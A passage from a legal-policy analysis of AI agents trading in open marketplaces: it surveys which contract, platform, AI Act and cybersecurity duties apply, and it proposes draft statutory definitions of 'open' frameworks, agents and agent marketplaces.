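The duties that do reach an open marketplace for bolts are mostly older and more general:

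- Contract law binds the traders. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so the manufacturer may have to pay for its agent's mistake.
- The operator can write identity checks, logs and a dispute procedure into its own terms.
- The Digital Services Act's duty to verify traders' identity applies to platforms where consumers buy from traders. A market in which only firms trade falls outside it.
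- Article 50 of the AI Act applies when one of the parties is a person, and data protection law applies when the messages contain personal data.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers agents that vendors sell, but generally not an agent that the manufacturer built for its own use.

If the agents find one another without a platform, in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, the platform duties apply to no one, and each deployer can rely only on its own contracts and precautions.

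### Wording to use in place of "open"

A drafter can avoid most of these problems by describing the fact that matters and leaving the word out. For the first case, a rule about frameworks could cover:

Software that runs an AI model in a loop and connects it to tools counts as open if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute its source code free of charge, whatever the model's terms.

The last clause stops a firm from treating a closed model as exempt because the code around it is public. It also lets legislators exempt the framework's developers from paperwork without exempting the firm that deploys the agent.

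For the second case:

An "open" AI agent is one that can load instructions or code from parties other than its provider and deployer and act on them with its own permissions, whether or not its source code is public.

The phrase "instructions or code" covers plain-text skills. A skill that the manufacturer's own programmers write wouldn't trigger the rule, but one from ClawHub would. The vendor's duties could then be to limit what each extension can access and to let users remove it.

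The third case is harder, because nearly every website has terms that a newcomer can accept with one click. A rule could cover:

A service through which AI agents make or accept offers for different persons is open if its operator admits agents that it neither supplied nor tested, without individually negotiating an agreement with the persons they act for.

This wording would cover a marketplace where any agent may register, but not one that signs a contract with each supplier. The operator of a covered marketplace could then have to keep shared records, have a way to suspend traders, and check identities, perhaps using methods from NIST's work on agent identity. Where no operator exists, the duty has to fall on "anyone who deploys an AI agent that acts on offers from agents whose principals the deployer has not identified". The manufacturer would come under that rule once it invited quotes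 from any supplier's agent, even if it had not changed its own agent.
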